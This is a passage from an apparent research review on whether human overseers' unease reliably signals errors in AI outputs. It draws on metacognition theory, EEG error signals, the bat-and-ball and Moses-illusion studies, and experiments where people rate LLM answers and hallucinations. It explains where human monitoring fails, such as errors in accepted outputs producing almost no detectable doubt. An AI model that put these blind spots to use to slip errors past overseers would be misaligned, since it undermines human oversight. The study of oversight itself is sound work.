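Fleming and Daw's own proposal, the second-order model, starts with two people, one who decides whether the movement is to the left or the right and another who rates how likely that decision is to be correct. Each has their own noisy evidence, which is partly correlated with the other's because both are watching the same screen. The rater can use both their own evidence and the decider's choice.

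Suppose the decider's and the rater's errors each have a spread of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The decider chooses "right", but the rater's evidence is −1, which points to the left. From that evidence alone, the rater would give "right" a 12% chance of being correct. But the decider is usually correct, so the choice is itself evidence for "right" and raises the chance to 35%. The rater therefore thinks the decider was probably wrong, but not overwhelmingly so. If the rater's evidence had been neutral, the rater would have relied on the decider's choice and put the chance at 72%.

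Fleming and Daw propose that people apply the same calculation to their own decisions, because the information behind a choice is rarely identical to the information behind confidence in it. Confidence can then draw on evidence that the decision did not use, which is how meta-d′ can exceed d′. In their simulations, people detect the most errors when this evidence is precise. They detect fewer as it becomes more like the evidence behind the decision, and none when the two are identical.

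This is suggestive for oversight, which actually involves two parties. An overseer who sees a case only through the AI's own summary has evidence that shares most of the AI's errors. On this model, that overseer would feel uneasy about few of the AI's mistakes, however attentive they were. Someone who had looked at the case separately would do better, even if their view were somewhat less precise. This is an extrapolation, since Fleming and Daw were writing about people's judgments of perception, but the mathematics does not depend on who makes the decision.

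The model also implies that a feeling of error is more accurate after acting. In an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, which Fleming and Daw reanalysed, people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. Their confidence distinguished correct from incorrect judgments better when they rated it after deciding than before. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports a similar gain in two experiments when people could use information from their own response. It may therefore help an overseer to commit to a verdict before considering whether it feels wrong, though nobody in these experiments was checking anyone else's work.

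Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, wrote that researchers still had to extend these models from simple, one-off choices to the longer, goal-directed decisions people make outside the laboratory. Reviewing a forty-page contract involves hundreds of small judgments, and it is unclear what "after the decision" would mean for most of them.

### Two brain responses to one's own errors

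Electrodes on the scalp pick up two brain signals when people make mistakes. The error-related negativity (ERN) is a brief negative voltage over the front and middle of the head at about the time of the wrong response. It probably originates in the medial frontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. The error positivity (Pe) is a slower and broader positive wave that typically peaks between 200 and 600 milliseconds after the response.

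The error positivity (Pe) is more closely linked to noticing a mistake than the error-related negativity (ERN) is. Desender and colleagues describe an early experiment in which people had to look away from a target and report whenever they looked the wrong way. The Pe was much larger for errors that people reported than for those they missed, while the ERN did not differ in size. Many later studies confirmed the result for the Pe, but results for the ERN have been mixed.

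Desender and colleagues argue that the Pe reflects the build-up of evidence that one's answer was wrong. In one task, people had to withhold a response on some trials and press a button as soon as they realised they had failed to. The Pe rose faster when they noticed the error sooner, but it reached about the same height each time and peaked close to the moment of the report, as one would expect if people reported an error when the evidence reached a set level. In another experiment, people rated their answers from "certainly wrong" to "certainly correct", and the Pe was generally larger the surer they were of having made a mistake. It did not differ between "probably correct" and "certainly correct" in the period the researchers had chosen to analyse. It did differ slightly later, but they advise caution about that result because they chose the later period after the fact.

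Di Gregorio (2019), in *Error-Related Brain Activity Reflects Independent Systems in Human Error Monitoring*, tested whether the error positivity (Pe) can occur without an earlier error-related negativity (ERN). Participants had to classify a central target and ignore the distractors around it, which always pointed to a wrong response. On some trials there was no target, so participants could not work out the correct response. When they responded to the distractors on these trials, they showed a Pe without an ERN. A person can apparently notice that an answer is wrong without a correct answer to compare it with. This resembles an overseer sensing a fault without knowing what the output should have been, although participants could see the distractors plainly and knew that they were always wrong.

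The ERN may still contribute to the feeling of error. People sometimes report sensing an error before they have finished making it, and Di Gregorio, Maier and Steinhauser (2022) found in *Early correlates of error-related brain activity predict subjective timing of error awareness* that the ERN peaked earlier when they did. Both responses follow a person's own action, so these experiments don't show whether anything similar happens when an AI makes the error.

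### Producing an answer and choosing between two

Gangemi and colleagues directly measured unease about reasoning. They gave 145 Italian psychology students a version of the bat-and-ball problem and an easy control. Only 30% solved the hard problem, and 100 of the 102 who failed gave the answer equivalent to 10 cents. 97% solved the control.

After each problem, the students filled in a questionnaire that the researchers had adapted from one for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The students read a description of an "unpleasant sensation that I was not behaving exactly as I should", then reported whether they had felt this and how strongly. Total scores could range from 0 to 24. In a second study, 148 other students from the same university solved similar problems, but chose between two answers instead of producing their own. For the hard problem, the choices were 5 cents and 10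 cents, and 34% chose correctly.

| Average unease (0 to 24) | Produced an answer | Chose between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, wrong answer | 16.5 | 14.2 |
| Hard problem, right answer | 8.8 | 11.3 |
| Easy problem, people who got the hard one wrong | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Easy problem, people who got the hard one right | 2.4 | 1.2 |

In both studies, students who got the hard problem wrong felt more unease about it than those who got it right. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, the gap was about 1.6 standard deviations in the first study, where students produced their own answers, but only 0.56 in the second, where they chose between given answers. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, then in a random pair of one student who was wrong and one who was right, the student who was wrong would report more unease about 88% of the time in the first study and 66% in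 the second, compared with 50% by chance.

The smaller figure is more relevant to oversight, because overseers usually judge an existing answer and seldom work one out from scratch. Most overseers probably have a harder task than the students, who chose between two answers and had the correct one in front of them. An overseer usually sees only the AI's answer and has to come up with any alternative unaided.

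The gap narrowed because unease was lower among students who chose the wrong answer than among those who had produced it, and higher among students who chose the right answer than among those who had produced it. Gangemi and colleagues suggest that seeing the intuitive answer in print makes it feel familiar, which heightens the conflict and makes the correct answer seem questionable too. Some uneasy students might also have chosen the right answer by luck, but the share of right answers rose only from 30% to 34%, so there could not have been many. The comparison is also between two separate studies, and students were not randomly assigned to them.

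Even the larger gap may not measure vague unease. The questionnaire is leading because it describes the feeling before asking about it. One item asks how far the sensation came from "the feeling that you didn't solve the task as you should", which is close to asking whether the answer was wrong. Students filled in the questionnaire afterwards, and Gangemi and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have suggested the feeling that students reported.

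Each student also solved only one hard problem, so the studies compare students who were wrong with students who were right. They don't show whether any one student feels more uneasy about wrong answers than right ones. Students who are bad at arithmetic may just feel uneasy about arithmetic. Gangemi and colleagues included the easy problem partly to rule this out, and the two groups reported about the same unease on it. But everyone's unease there was close to zero, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference in how readily students doubt themselves.

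Even students who got the hard problem right felt more uneasy about it than about the easy one. Those who produced the correct answer to the hard problem scored 8.8 for unease on it and 2.4 on the easy one. In the second study, where students chose an answer, those who chose correctly scored 11.3 and 1.2. Facing the hard problem in that study added about 10 points of unease even for people who got it right, while being wrong added only about 3 more. The feeling tracked difficulty more than error. It could still help an overseer decide which outputs to check, since hard cases probably contain more mistakes, but it would help much less in deciding which of the hard cases were wrong.

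### Errors under time pressure

A study of mental arithmetic avoids some of these problems by testing each person many times. Fernandez Cruz, Arango-Muñoz and Volz (2016), in *Oops, scratch that! Monitoring one's own errors during mental calculation*, showed volunteers sets of three numbers and asked whether the middle number was the exact average of the outer two, as it is in 7, 16 and 25. Participants had at most 2.5 seconds to answer, and less if they had been answering quickly. They then had two seconds to say whether they felt they had made an error. If they said no, they rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The researchers excluded engineers, mathematicians and physicists, who might have found the task too easy, and analysed data from 28 people.

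Participants answered 74% of the triplets correctly, not counting those they were too slow to answer, and reported a feeling of error after 21% of their answers. Fernandez Cruz and colleagues give a gamma of 0.74, but their formula differs from the usual one, which compares pairs of answers. They subtracted the number of answers that participants judged wrongly from the number they judged correctly and divided by the total, so a score of 0.74 means that participants judged 87% of their answers correctly. That figure makes the feeling seem more accurate than it was, because someone who never reported an error would have judged 74% of answers correctly and scored 0.48.

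Hit and false-alarm rates are more informative. Estimates from the group averages suggest that participants felt an error after roughly 65% of their wrong answers (hits) and 6% of their right ones (false alarms). By these estimates, the feeling was more than ten times as common after a wrong answer as after a right one, and the AUROC2 was about 0.80. About four in five of the answers that prompted the feeling were wrong, largely because the error rate in this task was high.

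The triplets whose middle number was the average were harder, and gamma was lower for them (0.67 against 0.79). Fernandez Cruz and colleagues suggest that difficulty made the feeling less accurate, but the drop in gamma does not show this, because the study's version of gamma also depends on the error rate. Participants got about 35% of these triplets wrong and 16% of the others. If they had sensed 65% of their errors and wrongly flagged 6% of their correct answers on both kinds, gamma would have been 0.68 and 0.79, nearly the same as the reported scores.

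Response time is very unlikely to explain these feelings of error, since right answers took 1.63 seconds on average and wrong ones 1.64. Difficulty had some influence. Participants reported more feelings of error when the middle number was close to the average but not equal to it, as in 25, 31 and 35, than when it was far off, even for triplets they had answered correctly. Some of the unease was therefore about the problem rather than the answer, as in the bat-and-ball studies.

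Fernandez Cruz and colleagues think that feelings of error came mostly from evaluation after the answer. Participants took longer to respond to the question about error when they had made one. They also took about 1.0 to 1.1 seconds to report a feeling of error, against 0.8 seconds to report none, as though they had kept checking and found something wrong. But errors were fairly rare, and people tend to slow down after any unusual event, which could also explain the delay.

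Time pressure probably makes the feeling of error look more reliable than it is. Desender and colleagues note that confidence tracks accuracy better when people have to hurry, because many hurried errors happen despite good evidence, which the person takes in a moment later. Participants in the arithmetic task could presumably have got most of the triplets right with a pencil and an extra minute. When someone misunderstands the problem, further thought leads back to the same answer, so they get no such chance to notice the mistake.

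The confidence ratings show that participants also had some sense of the errors they did not report. When they had denied feeling an error, their confidence averaged 5.1 for right answers and 3.4 for wrong ones, on a scale where 3 meant "unconfident" and 4 "confident". They must sometimes have answered "no" despite a doubt too faint to count as a feeling of error, which the yes-or-no question alone would have missed.

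The wording of the question may also matter. Thompson and her colleagues, who found little or no link between feelings and accuracy, asked people how right their answers felt. Fernandez Cruz and colleagues asked people whether they felt they had made an error, and suspect that the question prompted people to look for one. They cite memory research in which people were more overconfident when asked what they would remember than when asked what they would forget. The tasks also differed, so the wording may not explain the different results, and Fernandez Cruz and colleagues call for a study that asks people both questions about the same problems.

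## Does the feeling track errors made by an AI?

The students who doubted their arithmetic had done the sums themselves, whereas an overseer judges a machine's work. Researchers have often tested how well people do this, but have hardly ever asked them whether an output felt wrong. They usually asked how accurate an answer seemed, or how likely it was to be right. Such a rating is a graded first-order judgment. It shows whether people can tell right outputs from wrong ones, but not whether they have doubts beyond their stated opinion. Asking people how confident they are in their own rating comes closer to measuring unease, while asking how confident the AI seemed is a less direct measure than either.

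### How well people's doubts separate right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 122 people each read 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimate the probability that each answer was right. One group saw GPT-3.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, another saw PaLM 2's, and a third saw answers to trivia questions from a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got 50% to 63% of them right.

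The researchers then scored how well these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, using a measure much like AUROC2, where 0.5 is chance. They scored the models' own confidence the same way, based on the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers.

| Model that answered | People's ratings | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.602 | 0.746 |
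| GPT-4o mini | 0.592 | 0.781 |

People did only slightly better than chance. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal spread, people's scores correspond to a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4, against roughly 1 for the models. The published formula gives no credit for ties, so if the analysis followed it exactly, people who often gave the same round number scored too low. The score also differs slightly from an AUROC2, because people rated the AI's answer rather than their own verdict on it. Someone who gives an answer a 5% chance of being right is very confident that it is wrong, but this score treats that as a low rating.

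In the multiple-choice experiments, including later ones, participants also chose an answer themselves after seeing the AI's. They agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, the AI's answer was right 39% of the time, compared with about half the time overall. These figures imply that participants were about one and a half times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, so their doubts contained a little information about where the AI was wrong. But they didn't know enough to correct it. The answers they chose instead were right only 33% of the time, so they would have done better to keep the AI's.

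These participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, so real overseers may do better. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% scored 0.600 on GPT-3.5's answers and the others scored 0.579, which is no evidence of a real difference. However, self-ratings are a poor measure of what people actually know.

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) suggests that people without expertise may be especially swayed by superficial features of an answer, such as its length or a lack of hedging. It also mentions that people judge someone's confidence partly by how long they take to respond. A reader probably can't use an AI's response time this way, since it depends on things like server load and the length of the reply.

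### When the model voices its doubts

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of different lengths that expressed low, medium or high confidence. The 179 participants trusted an answer less when its explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am somewhat sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this task with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence.

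The wording in this experiment did not depend on the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that did, the researchers kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. In this subset, people's ratings separated right from wrong answers better than in the first experiment, for all three models. This was a simulation, and nobody used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Still, the result is good evidence that people can pick up a model's uncertainty when its wording conveys it.

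This improvement is little evidence about unease, because the participants were relying on the uncertainty the model expressed. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. An overseer who relies on the model's stated confidence will also miss the errors the model makes confidently, which are common. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that models' confidence typically scores between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In a simulation with a score of 0.71, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% required discarding 52% of the right answers.

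### Confidence in one's own rating

The experiment closest to measuring unease concerned hallucinations, false statements that an AI presents as fact. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 people each read nine answers to general questions. Three were true, three contained a minor hallucination and three a major one. The researchers had prompted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to write all three kinds and checked which were false. Participants rated each answer's accuracy and then their confidence in that judgment, both from 1 to 5. Some saw only the question and answer, some also saw three search results, and some had to search the web themselves.

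| Average rating (1 to 5) | True answer | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no search | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Confidence, no search | 3.91 | 3.53 | 3.74 |
| Accuracy, own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |
| Confidence, own search | 4.32 | 3.73 | 3.90 |

Without a search, participants gave minor hallucinations an average accuracy rating of 3.66, so they seem to have accepted many of them. But they were 0.38 points less sure of these ratings than of their ratings of true answers, as one would expect if they felt some unease about errors they had failed to catch.

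People may have been less confident about minor hallucinations simply because they gave them more middling accuracy ratings. Someone who rates an answer 3 out of 5 is probably undecided and would naturally report low confidence, so the confidence ratings may add nothing to the accuracy ratings. People were more confident about major hallucinations, even though these had an average accuracy rating almost exactly in the middle. That seems to count against this explanation, but an average of 3 can also come from a mixture of confident 1s and confident 5s. Comparing confidence among people who gave the same accuracy rating to a true and a false answer would show whether the explanation is right, but Nahar and colleagues don't report this comparison.

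Searching helped people recognise false answers, probably because about nine in ten sets of search results contained a correct answer. It also widened the difference in confidence between true answers and minor hallucinations, from 0.38 to 0.59 points. But the wider difference came from evidence people had looked up, so it doesn't measure their first feeling. People who enjoy analytical thinking were more confident in all their ratings, but they were better only at spotting major hallucinations, not minor ones.

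### How confident the AI seems

In a later experiment by the same group, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each saw 18 responses, a mix of true answers, hallucinations and, for four of the five groups, refusals to answer. The answers came from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants rated the accuracy of true answers at about 3.9 out of 5 and of hallucinations at about 3.1. They also estimated how confident the AI was in each response, from 0 to 100. The groups that saw refusals rated the AI as 9.5 points more confident in true answers than in hallucinations.

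The researchers asked the models to keep the false answers believable and leave out any warning that they might be wrong. The 9.5 points may therefore reflect readers' own doubts, which they attributed to the AI. But the false answers could also have sounded less assured. One of them stated that lawyers "can sometimes bend the truth", where the true answer was simply no. People may also give low ratings on every scale to an answer they dislike. The AI's apparent confidence and participants' satisfaction with the same response correlated at about 0.56.

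Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for reports of unease. Participants were more satisfied with hallucinations than with refusals, even though they recognised that the hallucinations were less accurate than true answers. Thumbs-up ratings like those in the GPT-4o case could therefore come from users who half suspected the answer was false.

Participants with a strong preference for definite answers over ambiguity were worse at noticing the difference. Their accuracy ratings for true answers and hallucinations differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 among those with a weak preference. The questions were about general knowledge and common misconceptions, such as whether swallowing gum is harmful or juice fasts detoxify the body. Many participants presumably knew some of the answers already, but an overseer of harder work could not count on knowing them.

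### Cases that people find unclear

People's uncertainty about a case may predict an AI's errors even if they never see its answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could recognise when another model had cited a particular factor, such as a job applicant's education, as a reason for its decision. Two of the researchers labelled 100 cases, marking each judgment as clear or a "maybe". The team then compared the models' judgments with the human consensus.

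| Model | Errors in 79 clear cases | Errors in 21 uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 (4%) | 6 (29%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 (5%) | 5 (24%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (5%) | 10 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 (6%) | 9 (43%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 8 (10%) | 7 (33%) |

"Maybe" works quite well as a warning that the model will get the case wrong. By these counts, it was 2.8 to 5.6 times as common when a model was wrong as when it was right. The area under the curve, calculated the same way as AUROC2, was between 0.65 and 0.79, far above what Steyvers and colleagues found.

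Models may make more errors in the cases where people feel uncertain because both find the same cases difficult. An overseer's uncertainty would then be a useful guide to which outputs need checking, even though it arises from the case and not from anything in the output. Alternatively, the "correct" labels could be less reliable in the uncertain cases. An error here means only that the model disagreed with the two annotators, so if their consensus were wrong in a fifth of the uncertain cases, a perfect model would appear to have a 20% error rate there. When the two annotators disagree, a majority vote can't settle which is right. Both explanations are probably partly true, and separating them would require labels from an independent source, such as a record of which factors determined each decision.

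*Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) has the opposite gap, in that it recorded students' confidence in judging AI outputs but not whether the outputs were correct. The study analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students described 962 exchanges with generative AI. For each exchange, the students rated the output as perfect, slightly flawed or seriously wrong, and rated their confidence in evaluating it from 1 to 5. The same student's confidence was on average 0.43 points lower when they saw minor flaws than when they thought the output was perfect. This estimate comes from only 25 of the 145 students, those who had rated some outputs perfect and others slightly flawed.

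Perhaps noticing one flaw made students wonder what else they had missed. That would be sensible, but the study can't show whether their doubts were accurate, because the drop in confidence would include both students who correctly saw a flaw in a bad output and students who wrongly saw one in a sound output. Students judged 82% of outputs perfect, and some of those presumably contained errors that didn't lower their confidence. They also had to write an extra explanation whenever they reported a flaw, which may have discouraged them from mentioning faint doubts.

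The journals show that a sense that something is off often concerns a problem other than error. Students described 172 occasions when they had intervened. In 74% of these, the output did not suit the task, for example because it was too generic, while only 17% involved a perceived error of fact, logic or form. In another 15%, the researchers could not identify a specific fault from the student's account. Some of these students may have acted on unease they couldn't explain, but others may just have wanted a clearer answer or written a careless journal entry.

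### Why accepting an output is the hard case

An overseer who rejects an output has usually found a specific error, such as a wrong date or a call to a function that doesn't exist. If they find nothing and accept the output, it may be sound or they may have missed an error. To know how much to trust their judgment that there is no error, they have to estimate whether they would have noticed one, which is hard when the kind of error is unfamiliar.

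Research on perception suggests that confidence is less informative in such cases. In studies by Meuwese and colleagues and by Mazor and colleagues, people reported whether something was present. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well when they said it was absent than when they said it was present.

Signal detection theory can explain this difference, though it does not require it. Take the overseer from the earlier example, who rejects 50% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, and suppose that unease rises steadily with the evidence of error. If the evidence varies equally for right and wrong outputs, AUROC2 is about 0.74 for acceptances and 0.67 for rejections, so unease is more informative after the overseer accepts an output. If the evidence instead varies twice as much for wrong outputs as for right ones, and the overseer still rejects the same share of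 each, AUROC2 rises to about 0.82 for rejections and falls to 0.50, which is chance, for acceptances.

This happens because the overseer easily catches the glaring errors, and many of those that remain look at least as clean as sound outputs. AI errors may well be like this, since a model can state a falsehood as smoothly as a fact. If so, an overseer's unease could be useless for finding errors in the outputs they accepted. Participants in the perception experiments also knew what they were looking for, whereas an overseer reading a long report has to rule out many kinds of error, some of which they have never encountered.

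Researchers could test this for AI outputs without a new experiment. Steyvers and colleagues have published data from multiple-choice experiments in which participants rated the AI's answer and then chose their own. Comparing the ratings of the right and wrong AI answers that participants went on to adopt would show whether doubt tracked error in those cases. The overall scores of about 0.6 give little reason for optimism. Participants also gave these ratings before committing to an answer, and research on people's own mistakes suggests that a feeling of error may become more accurate afterwards.

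### What evaluators believe about the system

How much weight an overseer should give unease depends partly on how reliable the system is, because the feeling is more often a false alarm when errors are rare. An overseer who trusts a reliable system despite some unease may therefore be reasoning correctly. This trust becomes a bias when the overseer's opinion of the system also affects how they look for or interpret evidence, because they then count the system's reputation twice.

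Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that a model was right most of the time but not always. The 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an answer and their confidence in it, questioned GPT-3.5 about the problem, and answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered three of the four correctly.

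Participants moved towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, but less when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would have moved, on average, to about 82% when the model was right and 69% when it was wrong. Participants were therefore somewhat sensitive to the model's errors, but not enough to resist them. Their final answers were correct 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. When the model was wrong, they reached the right answer in 72 of 192 cases (38%).

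The researchers read the conversations behind those 72 successes. In 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, though it had given the wrong one earlier. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. Only six participants succeeded without learning anything useful from the model. They may have had a hunch, but on a two-choice question they may equally have been lucky. Most participants who successfully doubted the model in this experiment had reasons, or at least evidence they could have pointed to.

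To reduce confirmation bias, half of the participants read arguments for both answers before the conversation. They moved less towards the model's answer and were more often correct when the model was wrong. But they were not significantly more accurate overall, and their final probabilities were less well calibrated. The arguments seem to have made people more willing to disagree with the model, but not much better at judging when they should.

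In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants could do online research to check long answers from GPT-4. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. In the search experiment by Nahar and colleagues, by contrast, searching lowered people's accuracy ratings for false answers. Looking things up evidently doesn't always correct a mistaken first impression, and it may remove justified unease.

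Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues think many successful participants answered from their own knowledge when they had it and deferred to the model otherwise. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and this becomes less common as models improve.

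## Do the brain and body register errors that the overseer misses?

Someone who accepts a wrong output may still have reacted to it without noticing. They might have read the false sentence a little more slowly, or their brain might have responded to it differently. If this happens reliably, overseers could learn to attend to faint reactions, and an instrument could warn those who felt nothing. To test this, researchers have to compare people's reactions to wrong outputs they accepted with their reactions to correct outputs they accepted. Comparing reactions to caught errors with reactions to correct outputs would only show that people react to errors they have noticed.

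### Brain responses to AI hallucinations

Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, made this comparison using AI-written descriptions of pictures. They recorded 27 people, mostly students, using electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. On each of 120 trials, a participant looked at a picture for six seconds, then read a description of it one word at a time. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote the descriptions, and half contained a hallucination, such as a wrong number of objects. Participants said whether each description matched the picture, and were right 84% of the time.

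When participants recognised a hallucination, their brain response to the false word was larger than their response to words in accurate sentences. The difference appeared within about a tenth of a second in some scalp regions, and in others it lasted until at least half a second after the word. When they missed a hallucination, their response did not differ significantly from their response to accurate words in any region at any time.

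The researchers also trained three classifiers, programs that learn to sort cases into categories, to distinguish the words using only the EEG. The table gives the range of their scores for single words, measured as area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance.

| Words compared | Trained on the same person | Trained on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised hallucinations and sound words | 0.91–0.94 | 0.80–0.86 |
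| Missed hallucinations and sound words | 0.49–0.53 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Recognised and missed hallucinations | 0.49–0.55 | 0.46–0.54 |

EEG appears to pick out the hallucinations that people have already recognised but not the ones they miss. Zhu and colleagues propose using it to detect hallucinations, and report that it scored higher than several automated methods, such as asking a model to check its own work. But overseers can simply report the errors they recognise. The classifiers may also have been detecting participants' verdicts rather than the errors, because participants had rejected all the recognised hallucinations and accepted all the sound sentences in the comparison. The study left out the sound sentences that participants wrongly rejected. If their brains responded to these as they did to recognised hallucinations, that would suggest the classifiers were detecting the verdict.

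The scores for missed hallucinations are weaker evidence than they look. If missed hallucinations produced the same EEG as sound words, the classifiers should have distinguished missed from recognised hallucinations almost as easily as they distinguished sound words from recognised hallucinations. They could not, even though the average responses to recognised and missed hallucinations differed significantly in a few regions.

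The classifiers probably had too few examples to learn from, since the published recognition rates imply that each participant missed only about seven hallucinated sentences. One classifier labelled every recognised hallucination correctly but found none of the missed ones when it had to tell them from sound words. A program that nearly always gives the more common answer would produce this result. The classifiers failed to find a difference that does exist, so they could also have overlooked a faint trace of the missed errors.

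The comparison of average responses is similarly limited. Zhu and colleagues calculate that it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Under the usual formula for a two-sided test with 27 people, the difference detectable with 80% probability would be closer to 0.56. The study therefore provides some evidence against a large trace, but little evidence about a small one.

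Zhu and colleagues suggest that participants may have subconsciously registered some of the hallucinations they missed. Their evidence is the N400, a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word fits its context poorly. In this time window, responses to recognised and missed hallucinations did not differ significantly. But the difference narrowly missed the conventional threshold of 0.05, with a p-value of 0.057 in five of the seven regions. If participants had registered the conflict, their response to missed hallucinations should also have differed from their response to non-hallucinated words, and it did not. The data are at least as consistent with participants not registering the errors.

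Participants may also have missed some errors because they never took in the relevant detail. The task required almost no expertise, but participants did have to remember the picture. Someone who didn't notice how many cups were on the table would have no reason to react to a wrong number. The study cannot separate these cases from those where the participant had the right information but overlooked the error.

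### Errors that readers overlook

Psychologists can separate missed errors from gaps in knowledge by testing people on facts they already know. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard the ark, most people say two, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Raposo and Marques (2013), in *The contribution of fronto-parietal regions to sentence comprehension*, gave 17 Portuguese speakers 160 statements to judge as true or false in a brain scanner. Forty contained a swap of this kind, such as a stepmother trying to kill Cinderella, rather than Snow White, with a poisoned apple. Afterwards the participants answered questions about the same facts. They had missed 60% of the swaps for which they later gave the right answer.

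The anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers associate with detecting conflict, and several frontal regions were more active when participants noticed a swap than when they missed it. Participants took 3.12 seconds on average to respond when they missed a swap and 2.93 seconds to judge a true statement. They may have slowed down because they half-registered the error, but the true statements were different sentences and may have been easier to read.

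Studies disagree about whether readers register such errors when they miss them. Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues (2011), in *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness*, recorded EEG while people read questions such as where to bury the survivors of an air crash, and found no sign of unconscious detection when people missed the anomaly. *Semantic anomalies at the borderline of consciousness* (2008) reports the same for eye movements, which were disrupted only when readers also reported the anomaly. Both attribute the misses to shallow processing. "Survivors" fits a sentence about a crash so well that readers do not use its full meaning, and so never encounter the conflict with "bury".

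By contrast, *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, a thesis supervised by Sanford, reports some evidence of unconscious processing in eye movements or EEG, but describes the effects as weak and in need of replication. In another eye-tracking experiment, people judged true and false statements, and anomalies caused delayed reading difficulty even when people had not detected them.

The N400 is also an imperfect sign of detection. Sanford and colleagues found no N400 effect for these difficult anomalies, although easier ones produced it. *Cross-linguistic variation in the neurophysiological response to semantic processing* reports that German speakers did show the effect when they detected a difficult anomaly, and that two further experiments confirmed the difference between German and English. If people can notice an error without an N400, its absence does not show that they failed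 to register the error.

A study of confidence comes closer to measuring unease. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) asked 100 people 20 trivia questions, half of which contained a swap. Participants first had five seconds to answer while remembering a pattern of crosses, which left them little chance to reflect. They rated their confidence, then answered again with no time limit. One option was that the question could not be answered as written. Participants chose this for 20% of the questions with a swap at first and 36% after reflection.

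Participants' average confidence in their first answer was 72% when they had missed a swap and 90% when they had correctly answered an undistorted question. Different participants saw the two versions of each question, so the drop is not due to harder subject matter, as it might have been in the bat-and-ball study. But it is partly due to ignorance. About 14% of the wrong answers were "don't know" or a wrong option other than the tempting one. If confidence in these was about 40%, as it was for wrong answers to undistorted questions, then confidence in the tempting answers was about 77%, which still leaves a gap of about 13 points.

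Most of the doubt concerned errors that participants went on to correct. Confidence was 0.85 standard deviations lower for these errors than for undistorted questions answered correctly both times, but only 0.13 lower for errors that participants kept after reflection. The smaller difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded the "don't know" answers. Doubt was also weaker for questions where the swap fooled more people. An overseer who has time to reconsider should probably act on such doubt, but it would be only a weak sign of the errors that remain after reconsidering.

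### Typing errors

The evidence that people react to errors they do not report is better when the errors are their own actions. In an experiment by the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump (2010), a computer secretly corrected some of the mistakes that skilled typists made and inserted mistakes into words they had typed correctly. The typists tended to take credit for the corrections and blame for the inserted errors. But they slowed down after their real mistakes, including the ones the computer had corrected, and not after the inserted ones.

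Typists sometimes even correct an error without reporting it. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, analysed 14,841 errors that experienced typists made while typing dictated words at speed. After each word, the typists said whether they had made an error, and they knew that a corrected error still counted. Yet in the first study they reported no error after 19% of the words in which they had pressed backspace, and in the second study after 10%. When the researchers asked about these words directly in the second study, the typists still denied in 61% of cases that they had tried to correct anything.

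Pinet and Nozari argue that the typists had not forgotten their corrections. People remember the beginning and end of a sequence best, so forgotten corrections should have been most common in the middle of words, but they were not. Careless answering is harder to rule out, because in the second study the typists also claimed to have attempted a correction on 825 trials where they had not pressed backspace. Some of the denials may have been similar mistakes.

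Even if every denial was sincere, the backspace key would reveal few of the errors that typists failed to report. By the published counts, they had pressed it for 16% of unreported errors in the first study and 11% in the second, compared with 31% and 46% of reported errors. Typing speed might reveal more, but a typist's reaction to a wrong keystroke depends on having meant to press a different key, and an overseer has no such intention to compare an AI's output with.

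### Lies

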